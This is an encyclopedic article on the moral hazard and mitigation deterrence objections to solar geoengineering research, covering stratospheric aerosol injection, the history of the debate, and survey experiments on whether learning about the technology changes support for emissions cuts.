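# Moral hazard and mitigation deterrence objections to solar geoengineering research

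## Solar geoengineering and the origin of the objection

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting a small part of incoming sunlight back to space. Many researchers call it solar radiation management or solar radiation modification (SRM). Nobody has yet tried it at a scale that would change the climate, and most research so far has been computer modelling. Even so, some scientists have long held that their colleagues should not study it. Their best-known objection is that if voters and governments come to believe that cheap cooling is on the way, they may do less to cut the greenhouse gas emissions that cause the warming. Writers on the subject call this the "moral hazard" objection, after the insurance term for taking less care when someone else bears the loss, or "mitigation deterrence", where mitigation means cutting emissions.

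### How the cooling would work, and its price

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). *A Cheap and Easy Plan to Stop Global Warming* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) describes a simple version outlined by the physicist David Keith, in which business jets with military engines climb to about 20 kilometres, well above the cruising height of airliners, and spray fine droplets of sulphuric acid. The sulphur combines with water vapour to form tiny sulphate particles, which scatter some sunlight back to space. In other versions, the aircraft release sulphur dioxide gas, which turns into the same kind of particle.

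The height matters because sulphate particles last one to two years in the stratosphere, but fall or wash out within about a week near the ground. In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen therefore estimated that a few percent of the sulphur that industry already emits would give a similar cooling if aircraft or balloons put it high enough.

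The best evidence that this works comes from volcanoes. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5 °C. The gas contained roughly 10 million tons of sulphur, of which 6 million tons were still aloft six months later. By the calculation Crutzen used, those 6 million tons cut the energy reaching the Earth by 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts per square metre for each million tons. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so cancelling it would require keeping about 5.3 million tons of sulphur in the stratosphere, with aircraft replacing the particles that fell out. This estimate is scaled from one eruption, and the amount of cooling per ton remains uncertain because it depends on where and in what form the sulphur is injected.

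The cost is low by the standards of climate policy. Crutzen put it at $25–50 billion a year for a programme smaller than the one just described, and later engineering estimates are lower. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10–20 billion at full scale, compared with about $1 trillion a year to cut emissions. The equipment is also modest. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) estimates that cooling the planet by 1 °C by mid-century would take a hundred or more specialised aircraft, and counts ten states with the technical means.

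The costs of the two measures also grow differently. Keith (2000) pointed out that emissions cuts become steeply more expensive once a country has made the easy ones; he gave $100–500 per ton of carbon for cuts beyond about half. The unit cost of reflecting sunlight hardly rises with the amount of cooling, because the method is not tied to the scale of emissions. An operator could in principle offset all of the warming, or more, at about the same price per unit. Keith nevertheless judged the cost figures largely irrelevant to real decisions about cutting emissions, because the two measures distribute their costs and benefits differently and much of what is at stake has no price.

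### What it leaves untouched

Reflecting sunlight does not remove carbon dioxide. The gas keeps accumulating as long as people emit it, and the oceans keep absorbing part of it and becoming more acidic, whatever the temperature. Reflecting sunlight also would not restore the earlier climate. Climate models consistently project that SAI would begin to lower the average temperature within months, but Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that the cooling would be uneven and would alter rainfall, and that in some regions the models differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease.

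Solar geoengineering also carries the risk of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a large programme stopped suddenly. The risk arises because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the reflective particles last only a year or two. Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that the particles mask "ecological debt". In their simplified climate model, today's carbon dioxide concentration of about 427 parts per million corresponds to 1.4 °C of warming since preindustrial times, and a concentration of 560 corresponds to 2.3 °C. A programme that held warming at 1.4 °C while the concentration climbed to 560 would therefore mask 0.9 °C, and if it failed, that warming would arrive far faster than ordinary climate change. Crutzen had counted the particles' short life as a safety feature, since operators could stop and let the atmosphere recover within a few years. He was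 right about a small or brief programme, but stopping would be dangerous after decades of rising emissions.

The size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles are masking, which depends on how far emissions have fallen in the meantime. So if the prospect of cheap cooling did weaken the will to cut emissions, which is the objection's premise, it would also make the cooling more dangerous to rely on.

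### From taboo to research programme

For decades an informal taboo kept most climate scientists away from the subject. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says that geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time" and that people typically saw it as a way to deter mitigation. Keith wrote in 2000 that policy analysts had argued vigorously over whether public reports on climate change should mention geoengineering at all, because some of them feared that policymakers would take it too seriously and put off cutting emissions.

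Keith applied the phrase "moral hazard" to the problem in that article. He asked whether merely knowing of a cheap, low-risk method would "weaken the political will" to deal with climate change, and he drew the analogy with insurance. He also saw that the worry applies even to a good technology. In his example, countries have agreed to hold carbon dioxide below 600 parts per million and later to bring it under 450. Cuts then turn out to cost more than they expected, and the climate proves more sensitive. Someone proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the harm while concentrations peak. Keith argued that the sunshade might be the best choice for society and still be a moral hazard if it encouraged countries to retreat from the cuts they had agreed.

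Crutzen's 2006 essay did the most to open the subject to discussion. Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, began with air pollution. He cited an estimate that sulphur from burning fossil fuels contributes to more than 500,000 premature deaths a year. This sulphur also cools the planet, so cleaning the air exposes warming that the pollution had masked. A much smaller quantity of sulphur in the stratosphere might replace the lost cooling. Crutzen told Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, that "desperation" at the lack of international action on emissions had driven him to consider the idea. He wrote in his essay that research "should not be tabooed", but also that the possibility "should not be used to justify inadequate climate policies". He thought it would be best to cut emissions enough to make the scheme unnecessary, but that this looked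 like "a pious wish".

In one of several replies the journal ran alongside the essay, another atmospheric chemist, Ralph Cicerone, described the concern that such ideas might "undercut human resolve to deal with the cause of the original problem". Three years later, *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues, 2009) listed four reasons why scientists had done so little research: fear of unforeseen side effects, this concern, fear of international quarrels over the right temperature, and ethical opposition to altering the climate on purpose. The ten experts, including Keith, had met for a week to plan a decade of research into cooling the planet quickly in an emergency. They declined to say whether anyone should carry out the plan.

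The group argued that how far solar geoengineering reduced the perceived need for emissions cuts would depend on what the research found. If the side effects proved severe or unpredictable, the technology would have little effect on emissions policy. The group concluded that nobody could yet say clearly which way encouraging research would affect emissions cuts. Its members might have done such research themselves, and they based this judgement on argument, not on data about how people had behaved. The convener, Steven Koonin, was chief scientist of the oil company BP during the study, and the group, aware of how this might look, added a note saying that BP had paid for none of it.

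Critics such as the Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton were not reassured. In the EuTRACE Journal (2013), he predicted that politicians would seize on any plausible method that got them "off the hook". He thought governments and energy companies were keeping their distance from the research because they feared the public would accuse them of evading their responsibilities, and that support would be almost impossible to stop once it became respectable.

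Solar geoengineering research came closest to respectability in March 2021, when a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed a federal research programme of $100–200 million over five years. Keith told Axios' *Warming up to solar geoengineering* (2021) that the whole world was then spending about $10 million a year, so the proposal would have meant two to four times as much from one country. In National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), the committee wrote that solar geoengineering was no substitute for emissions cuts, and asked for regular checks and "exit ramps" for ending the programme. It also conceded a real possibility that, as the objection holds, someone could use the programme as a rationale to undermine efforts to reduce emissions. It still recommended going ahead, because governments might one day face intense pressure for drastic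 action, or another country's deployment, and would then need to understand solar geoengineering.

Opposition was already strong enough to stop experiments. In the same years, Harvard researchers were planning to release chalk particles from a high-altitude balloon. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), they cancelled a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous groups and environmental organisations opposed it, and abandoned the project in 2024. In January 2022, ten months after the Academies' proposal, a group of academics published the case for an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. They asked governments to end public funding for the technology and to refuse outdoor experiments and patents. Hundreds of researchers signed their open letter.

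### The position in late 2026

Research money has nonetheless grown, and much of it now comes from outside the United States government. The largest public programme with a recent figure available is run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk science. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) puts its spending on what it calls climate cooling at £56.8 million, which covers governance studies, modelling and a few small outdoor experiments. Private investors have put $60 million into Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up, and the Degrees Initiative, a charity, supports 170 researchers in the Global South. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) treated as the field's emergence into public view. Opponents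 also see growth, and Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (2026), a survey for activists, described funding for high-altitude work as "increasing massively".

Solar geoengineering has varied opponents. The non-use campaign includes academics and environmental groups. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, but much of the American legislation was partly inspired by the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which claims that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. Mexico announced a ban after a small company launched balloons carrying sulphur there. Two proposed resolutions on the subject failed at the UN Environment Assembly.

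Meanwhile, emissions politics is going badly. The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels, when many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. Delegates did adopt some lesser decisions, and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge to meet 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035. But talks on the conference's work programme for emissions cuts also ended without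 consensus, and the failed draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C, the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, within a few years.

Supporters of research, including Keith and the funders in London and Reykjavik, fear that emissions will fall too slowly to prevent severe harm, and that some government will then use a technology whose effects nobody has properly studied. Opponents fear that the research itself will help slow emissions cuts. In the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh argues that solar geoengineering would make the emissions that cause warming "easier to continue" and would oblige later generations to keep using it. Her co-author Aarti Gupta said that the failure in Antalya should make people "even more wary" of those who cite the coming breach of 1.5 °C as a reason to promote solar geoengineering.

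## What moral hazard and mitigation deterrence mean

The phrase "moral hazard" comes from the nineteenth-century insurance industry, and it was vague from the start. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a commentator who in 1885 called it "rather a jumble of ideas". Some people used it for customers who burn down a building to collect the insurance money, others for any customer with careless habits or bad character. Economists later narrowed it to a change in behaviour that insurance causes or worsens and that the insurer cannot detect. For example, an owner may decide against an expensive fire protection system because the insurer would pay for a fire, even if the owner doesn't want the building to burn.

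### Lin's insurance analogy

The law professor Albert Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, explains how moral hazard might apply to the climate by comparing solar geoengineering to an insurance policy. The insurer is the government body that sponsors or approves the work, and the insured are the voters or policymakers who might be tempted to cut emissions less. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, apply the same analogy to research alone, where a public that knows its government is researching a backup may lose some of its motivation to cut emissions.

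According to Lin, the prediction that insured people take less care assumes that they respond rationally to incentives, that they control how much care they take, and that money fully compensates them for their loss. When one of these assumptions fails, the effect tends to shrink. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of motorists who were uninsured. Other studies of car insurance found weaker effects, which Lin attributed to money not fully compensating injured drivers.

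The assumption about compensation is the doubtful one in the climate case. Reflecting sunlight would compensate for only part of the damage, so a well-informed public would still have strong reasons to cut emissions. Lin worried that the public would not be well informed and would mistake solar geoengineering for a comprehensive climate policy.

He also conceded that the analogy is imperfect, because an insurance company and its customer have different interests, whereas the interests of a government and its voters overlap. But he thought moral hazard was so common elsewhere, from bank deposits to building on flood plains, that anyone who expects solar geoengineering to be an exception should have to show why. This presumption is weaker than it seems, because in most of his examples one party profits from the risk and another pays for the losses.

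### Why many writers reject the term

Wagner and Merk, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call "moral hazard" a "misnomer" because in economics it usually refers to conflicting incentives between two parties. They also dislike the word "moral" because it makes any trade-off between solar geoengineering and emissions cuts look like a failing. Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, searched the legal, economic and insurance literature and concluded that writers on geoengineering had generally misapplied the term. They suggested that this might explain why experimenters had trouble finding the expected effect. If they are right, failing to find moral hazard in the strict sense does not show that emissions cuts are safe, because several other things could reduce them.

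Risk compensation occurs when people behave less carefully because they feel better protected, even though they bear the loss themselves. In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) prefer this term when the same person decides both to use a protection and to take the risk, as with condoms. They add that a case is closer to moral hazard proper when a government decides whether to provide or publicise a technology, because the government is separate from the people who respond to its decision.

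The classic example of risk compensation is car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that motorists responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, so the rules improved safety less than their designers had expected. Researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since. According to Lin, Glenn Blomquist concluded in 1988 that safety regulation had protected motorists, though less than predicted, and had made people outside the cars less safe. In a 2000 review, James Hedlund found risk compensation after some safety measures but not others, and noted that it is hard to prove, refute or measure.

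Hedlund's review also found that the effect depends on how visible the measure is, how much it changes people's sense of danger, what motivates their behaviour, and how much control they have over the risk. A driver feels the seat belt and controls the accelerator, whereas a citizen who reads about solar geoengineering has almost no control over the climate. The government of a large country has much more control and can save money by delaying emissions cuts, so the comparison with drivers suits governments better than individuals. Later generations correspond to Blomquist's pedestrians, because they would live with the masked warming that earlier generations had left them.

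"Crowding out" is a more neutral term, since it means only that more of one measure leads to less of another. Wagner and Merk illustrate it with statins. A patient who already exercises the right amount might sensibly do slightly less after starting the pills. But most people exercise far too little, just as most countries do too little about emissions, and the pills may become another excuse not to exercise. Wagner and Merk describe this as closer to a "lack of self-control" than to moral hazard, because the patient knows what would be best and takes the easier course. The prescription might instead alarm the patient into exercising more. In the climate debate, this kind of response is called crowding in, or reverse moral hazard.

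Deliberate obstruction is different again because it does not require anyone to feel safer. A company or state that depends on fossil fuel revenue may promote solar geoengineering as an alternative to emissions cuts that it would have opposed anyway. Wagner's book *Geoengineering* calls the extreme case "mitigation obstruction". The technology gives people who already opposed cuts a new argument, which affects emissions only if it persuades someone else.

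### Mitigation deterrence

The social scientist Duncan McLaren offered a broader account in 2016, which he and two colleagues restated in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018). They define mitigation deterrence as the prospect that introducing or merely considering another climate measure will reduce or delay emissions cuts, whether a lobbyist planned this or nobody intended it. The other measure may be solar geoengineering, carbon removal, adaptation, or even a different way of cutting emissions, as when a government waits for a new clean-energy technology instead of building wind farms now. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* uses "displacement" for the same idea because "deterrence" suggests a threat.

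Markusson and colleagues describe deterrence as "not inherently problematic". In McLaren's analysis, whether it does harm depends partly on the gap between how well the technology appears to substitute for emissions cuts and how well it really does. Decision-makers are more likely to choose the technology if they think it is equally effective and cheaper, and if they are wrong, the climate is harmed. Lin found such a gap in a 2010 British public dialogue, where participants called stratospheric aerosols "easy to switch off", apparently disregarding termination shock.

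The other is how many goals governments have for climate policy. If the only goal is to hold down the average temperature, solar geoengineering is a fairly close substitute for emissions cuts. But governments also cut emissions to clean the air, which Markusson and colleagues regard as a strong motive in China and India, and to create jobs in new industries. International agreements are also meant to put more of the burden on the countries that can best afford it and that gained most from fossil fuels. Reflecting sunlight serves none of these other goals, so solar geoengineering is a worse substitute for governments that have more of them.

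Markusson and colleagues doubt that telling decision-makers how poorly a technology substitutes for emissions cuts would be enough to prevent mitigation deterrence. They argue that how good a substitute looks depends on the analyst's goals, and that comparing technologies only by their cost and effect on the climate assumes narrow goals. They also argue that promised technologies can enter official plans because they suit powerful industries, even when officials are well informed. Their argument is theoretical and mainly concerns carbon removal. They identify plausible mechanisms but don't measure how much any of them has reduced emissions cuts.

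Jebari and colleagues, a group of philosophers, social scientists and climate scientists, regard McLaren's framework as progress but would drop the terms "moral hazard" and "mitigation deterrence". They argue that while an insurer has to price a policy on the expectation that customers will take more risks, a government can change how people respond, for example with incentives that keep emissions falling. They therefore propose to study "risk-response feedback", meaning all the ways in which people and institutions might react to a whole package of climate policies. For example, a sea wall might make people more willing to pollute, or it might remind them of the danger and encourage them to pollute less. They want researchers to estimate the combined effect and look for other measures to add to the package that would counteract any harm.

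Jebari and colleagues also argue, without offering data, that the phrase "moral hazard" may itself do damage. They say the phrase presents solar geoengineering and emissions cuts as alternatives, and that the more often people hear them described that way, the more likely they are to treat them that way.

A more serious problem with their proposal is that it relies on governments to adopt the additional measures. Many critics of research expect governments to look for an excuse to avoid emissions cuts, and a government that wanted such an excuse would have little reason to adopt a package designed to protect those cuts.

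### The objection as a chain of claims

Set out in full, the usual objection to research makes six claims:

1. Research makes people more aware of solar geoengineering.
2. People or institutions come to see it as a substitute for cutting emissions.
3. Their will to cut emissions, or their incentive to do so, weakens.
4. Governments adopt weaker climate policies as a result.
5. Emissions end up higher than they would otherwise have been.
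6. The added harm outweighs the benefit of the research.

Each of these can be false even if everything above it is true. The public may not notice the research. Almost two decades after Crutzen's essay, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo described the American public as largely unaware of any alternatives to conventional emissions cuts. People who do hear of the research may decide that the technology is too dangerous to replace any emissions cuts. Others may accept that it could replace some cuts and still want more of them, because a plan to dim the sun makes climate change sound more serious than they had thought.

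Public support for cutting emissions may weaken without changing policy, since governments have other reasons to cut them. Policy may weaken without raising emissions, if a government abandons a target it was going to miss anyway or if clean power has become the cheapest choice. Even if emissions do rise, the research may still be worth having. Wagner and Merk point out that health insurance, condoms, seat belts and Benjamin Franklin's fire brigade in Philadelphia all faced the moral hazard objection, and all reduced death and suffering. These examples show that some riskier behaviour need not cancel the benefit of a protection. They do not show that solar geoengineering would turn out as well, because stopping it would quickly bring on the warming it had postponed, and disbanding a fire brigade carries no similar risk.

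The uncertainties also compound. If each of the first five claims had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. But that figure covers only one way mitigation could be deterred. Planners may write a future technology into an emissions target even if nobody's will to cut emissions has weakened, and a lobby may use the technology to defeat a law that most voters support. SRM360 notes that we can't learn from studies of individual reactions how companies, interest groups or governments might respond. Good evidence that the public remains committed to cutting emissions would therefore answer only the version of the objection that depends on public opinion.

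### Would fewer emissions cuts be a mistake?

Most of the debate has been about whether emissions cuts would fall. In *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research* (2014), the philosopher David Morrow asked why it would be bad if they did. He observed that a sufficiently effective technology might justify smaller cuts. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* defines moral hazard as requiring an "inefficient increase in risk-taking behavior". On that definition, showing that emissions cuts fell is not enough to establish that solar geoengineering creates a moral hazard, because the increase in risk-taking must also be inefficient.

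Almost everyone in the debate says that solar geoengineering must not delay emissions cuts, but Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, shows that they do not all mean the same thing. A common argument for the technology is that policies that reduce costs are good, other things being equal, and that safe solar geoengineering would reduce the cost of warming. Clark points out that moving away from fossil fuels more slowly would also reduce costs, provided that society could avoid the consequences of the extra emissions, because power plants could run to the end of their working lives and workers would have longer to retrain. The same argument therefore supports cutting emissions more slowly, and economic models that weigh costs against benefits give the same result.

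"Delay" therefore has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that without solar geoengineering a country ought to cut its emissions by 60% but would actually cut them by 40%. With it, the most cost-effective cut is 50%, and the country manages 35%. The country cuts five percentage points less than it otherwise would have. Its shortfall from the original 60% goal, which Clark thinks is the baseline most people have in mind, grows from 20 points to 25. Its shortfall from the most cost-effective policy, which is the baseline modellers must mean if they are consistent, shrinks from 20 points to 15. A critic and a modeller could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

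Clark sides with the critic. If governments used solar geoengineering to emit more, later generations would have to remove the additional carbon dioxide and keep the cooling going until they had done so, because stopping sooner would cause termination shock. She compares this to addiction, in which a person's life becomes organised around the next dose. At the upper end of some projections, societies would remove 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Doing that with machines that filter the air would take about 300 exajoules of energy annually, more than half of the world's current energy use.

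The argument is strongest where people alive today keep the savings from slower emissions cuts and their descendants pay for carbon removal. It would be weaker if those savings made later generations much richer, or if removal became cheap. Clark also grants that a large removal industry could bring other benefits. Her conclusion is narrower than the usual objection, because she argues against using solar geoengineering as a reason to emit more and takes no position on whether scientists should study it.

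## Surveys: does learning about solar geoengineering change support for emissions cuts?

Most of the evidence on the objection comes from survey experiments. A researcher recruits several hundred or several thousand people and randomly assigns some of them to read a short text about solar geoengineering, while a control group reads nothing on the subject. Everyone then answers the same questions about climate policy, such as whether they would vote for a carbon tax. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the likely cause. An ordinary poll can't show this, because people who have already heard of solar geoengineering may differ from everyone else in other ways, such as how closely they follow climate news.

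These experiments test whether people who know about solar geoengineering come to see it as a substitute for emissions cuts, and whether they then want fewer cuts. These are the middle claims in the chain. The experiments cannot show that research makes people more aware of solar geoengineering, because participants learn about it from the experimenter, or that governments act on public opinion.

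Few participants know anything about solar geoengineering beforehand. The social psychologist Kaitlin Raimi told Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, in late 2025 that only 15 to 25% of people in the relevant studies said they had heard of it. She thought even that was probably too high, because people tend to overstate what they know. For most participants, the experimenter's text is the first thing they have read about the subject. This allows a clean comparison, but it also leaves them with little prior knowledge to judge the text by.

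### Why the effect could go either way

Raimi prefers the term "risk compensation" to "moral hazard", and she compares the feared response to filling a bucket. If solar geoengineering deals with part of the danger, people feel that less of it remains for emissions cuts to address.

Learning about solar geoengineering may instead increase support for emissions cuts by making people more alarmed about climate change. Researchers call this the "clarion call" explanation of reverse moral hazard. In *The results are in*, the climate scientist Peter Irvine recalls a British public dialogue around 2010 at which an older man took him aside, asked whether scientists were seriously thinking about solar geoengineering, and said that climate change must be worse than he had thought.

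The explanation has several versions. The man at the dialogue took the scientists' interest as information about the climate. Other people may fear the technology itself and want emissions cuts so that nobody has to use it. *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) also cites a suggestion that many people think polluters should make sacrifices and dislike a technical solution that would let them avoid doing so.

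People are less wary of carbon removal than of solar geoengineering. If alarm drives the "clarion call" effect, in which learning about solar geoengineering raises support for emissions cuts, then learning about carbon removal should raise support less. A 2017 experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues fits this prediction. It found that learning about carbon removal could lower support for emissions cuts, apparently because participants then saw climate change as less of a threat.

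### Experiments in Britain and the United States

In 2016 the social scientist Malcolm Fairbrother published an experiment with a nationally representative sample of people in Britain. Some read a brief introduction to solar geoengineering, and all said whether they would pay taxes on polluting energy and how far they trusted climate science. For most people the introduction made no difference to either answer. But among political conservatives who answered the tax question first, those who had read about solar geoengineering trusted climate science more. Fairbrother saw this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike the regulation that seems to follow from it.

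The Cultural Cognition Project, Dan Kahan's research group at Yale, had reported a similar result from an experiment in both countries. Participants assessed a scientific study of climate change, some after reading about geoengineering. The group found no support for the moral hazard hypothesis and concluded that the information might make people less divided over climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment rested on a false premise, because its text oversold geoengineering as a way to avoid the cost of emissions cuts. The finding on polarization has not held up well. When Raimi and three colleagues ran their own experiment in the United States, reading about geoengineering did not reduce conservatives' doubts about human-caused climate change.

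In *In search of weakened resolve*, Austin and Converse (2021) tested eight times, with 2,514 participants in all, whether realistic information about climate engineering weakens people's commitment to emissions cuts. Climate engineering includes carbon removal as well as solar geoengineering. Commitment here seems to mean roughly what Austin (2020) measured in the seven earlier experiments of *Geoengineering and Licensing*, which tested whether people felt that cuts were urgent and whether they were motivated to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Neither work found compelling evidence of a decline. At least one later paper lists Austin and Converse among the researchers who found that information tends to increase efforts to cut emissions, but Austin and Converse reported only that they had found no strong or reliable effect.

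Their eight experiments averaged about 314 people each. If half of them read the text, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). Any single experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. Finding no effect in all eight is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

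Cherry and colleagues reported an increase in support for emissions cuts. On 4 June 2020 they asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote in a national referendum on a carbon tax. The tax would start at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and cost the average person $10 a month, and the revenue would pay for clean energy, clean air and water, and local development. About half had first read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering, and 68.7% of them supported the tax, compared with 65.5% of the control group.

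If the summary had no effect, about 17% of such experiments would still show a gap of at least 3.2 points (p = 0.172), which is above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The gap became significant only when Cherry and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, including their age, worldview, and how effective or harmful they thought the tax would be. The adjusted gap was 3.5 points (p = 0.040).

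But participants gave their opinions of the tax after reading the summary. Suppose the summary convinced some people that a carbon tax would work, and they voted for it as a result. Comparing only people who think equally well of the tax removes that part of the summary's effect. The comparison is also no longer random, because it compares people in the control group who already believed in the tax with people who needed the summary to persuade them. This can bias the result in either direction.

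The adjustment mainly made the gap look more certain and barely changed its size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the information raised support, but better evidence that it did not lower support by much. The unadjusted figures imply a likely range from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 7.8.

Cherry and colleagues also sorted participants by worldview on two scales. The first separates hierarchical people, who think everyone has a proper role in society, from egalitarians, who reject social ranking. The second separates individualists, who stress self-reliance, from communitarians, who stress collective responsibility. Each participant appears on both scales in the table.

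| Worldview | Support for the carbon tax, control group | Support after reading the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchical | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Communitarian | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Individualist | 47.0% | 46.7% |

The whole increase came from egalitarians and communitarians, most of whom already supported the tax. Support did not change among the people whose votes a carbon tax campaign would most need.

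### How the wording changes the answer

The clearest decline in support comes from a 2019 experiment by Raimi and her colleagues, in which American participants read one of several descriptions of geoengineering. Those given the most optimistic description read that geoengineering was a "great" solution and that "we wouldn't have to do much more" to stop the worst effects of climate change. They worried less about climate change and gave less support to policies that cut emissions. Support did not fall significantly among participants who read that the technology might solve part of the problem.

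Later authors disagree about the effect of the remaining version, which described geoengineering as disastrous. Irvine says that only the optimistic description had a statistically significant effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say that the experiment found lower support whatever the wording. Raimi and her colleagues wrote in their abstract that the alarming version made people see geoengineering as riskier, which lowered support for emissions cuts. They were probably describing an indirect effect. The text may have lowered support through perceived risk and raised it in some other way, leaving little overall difference from the control group. If so, both Irvine's account and the abstract can be right. But the indirect effect still does not fit well with the clarion call explanation, according to which people who find the technology more frightening should want more emissions cuts.

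The reaction to the optimistic version is easier to explain. If a technology really could stop the worst effects of climate change, there would be less reason to pay for emissions cuts, so people who believed the text drew a sensible conclusion from a false description. Lin had warned that the public might mistake solar geoengineering for a comprehensive climate policy in this way. A text that presents it as a risky supplement doesn't give readers that reason to support cuts less. Whether public support would weaken in practice therefore depends partly on which description people see first. Raimi thinks most people will believe whatever they are told first.

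In *Public response to solar geoengineering*, Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023) report experiments in which different media accounts of stratospheric aerosol injection had strong and lasting effects on people's beliefs about the technology and their support for it.

Support for solar geoengineering may depend more on who presents it than on how it is described. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which sources from different parties presented the technology to 2,000 American voters as a complement to emissions cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own party strongly influenced support for the technology, and outweighed any effect of the wording.

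American opinion has not yet split along party lines. In Policy & Politics' *Not Yet Partisan* (2026), Koski and Manson report that worldview explains attitudes to solar geoengineering better than party does. Raimi expects this to change. Republicans made most of the recent proposals to ban the technology in American states, and she thinks voters will follow politicians who make it a partisan issue. If she is right, experiments on people who had no opinion beforehand may soon poorly predict how Americans react.

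### A four-group experiment in 2025

In September 2025 Damian Antoan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published an experiment that avoided several of the earlier problems. They surveyed 2,509 US residents on 30 April 2024. Like Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo in their 2024 experiment, they registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to search the data for a striking result and present it as the one they were looking for. They also measured everything they adjusted for, such as political ideology and concern about warming, before participants read the texts.

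All participants first read that carbon dioxide warms the planet like a blanket, and that past emissions will go on warming it for hundreds or even thousands of years. Chance then divided them into four groups:

- The control group read nothing more.
- The decarbonisation group read that cutting emissions is essential, with a list of key steps.
- The SAI group read that emissions cuts will not immediately repair the atmosphere and that scientists are studying other ways to cool the planet, followed by an account of stratospheric aerosol injection with some of its risks and benefits.
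- The last group read both messages.

The text about SAI did not say whether the technology would replace emissions cuts or supplement them, so participants had to infer this.

Participants then rated eight policies, among them a carbon tax, an international treaty on emissions, stricter fuel efficiency standards and more nuclear power. Antoan and colleagues averaged the ratings into one score. They also checked whether participants had taken in the text by asking them which of four technologies some experts regard as promising. About 70% of those who had read about SAI chose the release of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, compared with about 20% of those who had not.

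Average support for the eight policies hardly changed. People who read both messages scored 0.053 standard deviations higher than the control group (p = 0.099), enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The SAI message alone also had a slightly positive effect that was not significant. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.06 standard deviations for the group that read both messages. If the estimate for the SAI message alone is about as precise, that message probably did not reduce support by more than 0.06 standard deviations, a much tighter limit than the smaller experiments could set.

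The message about the need to cut emissions had no significant effect either, which suggests that short messages barely change views on climate policy, whatever their content. This makes the result for SAI less reassuring, because people who did not respond to one paragraph in favour of emissions cuts might still respond to years of news coverage that made cuts seem less necessary.

The effect was larger among people who had said they were "not concerned at all" or only "slightly concerned" about global warming. Reading about SAI raised their support for the policies by about 0.12 standard deviations, though the difference between them and everyone else narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Liberals, if anything, became slightly less supportive, and other participants slightly more. Cherry and colleagues had found their increase among egalitarians and communitarians, many of whom are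 probably liberals. Since the two experiments suggest opposite political patterns, it would be unwise to base a communication strategy on either. Antoan and colleagues suggest that people who already strongly support emissions cuts have little room to become more supportive. That could explain their own result, but not the six-point rise among egalitarians in Cherry and colleagues' experiment.

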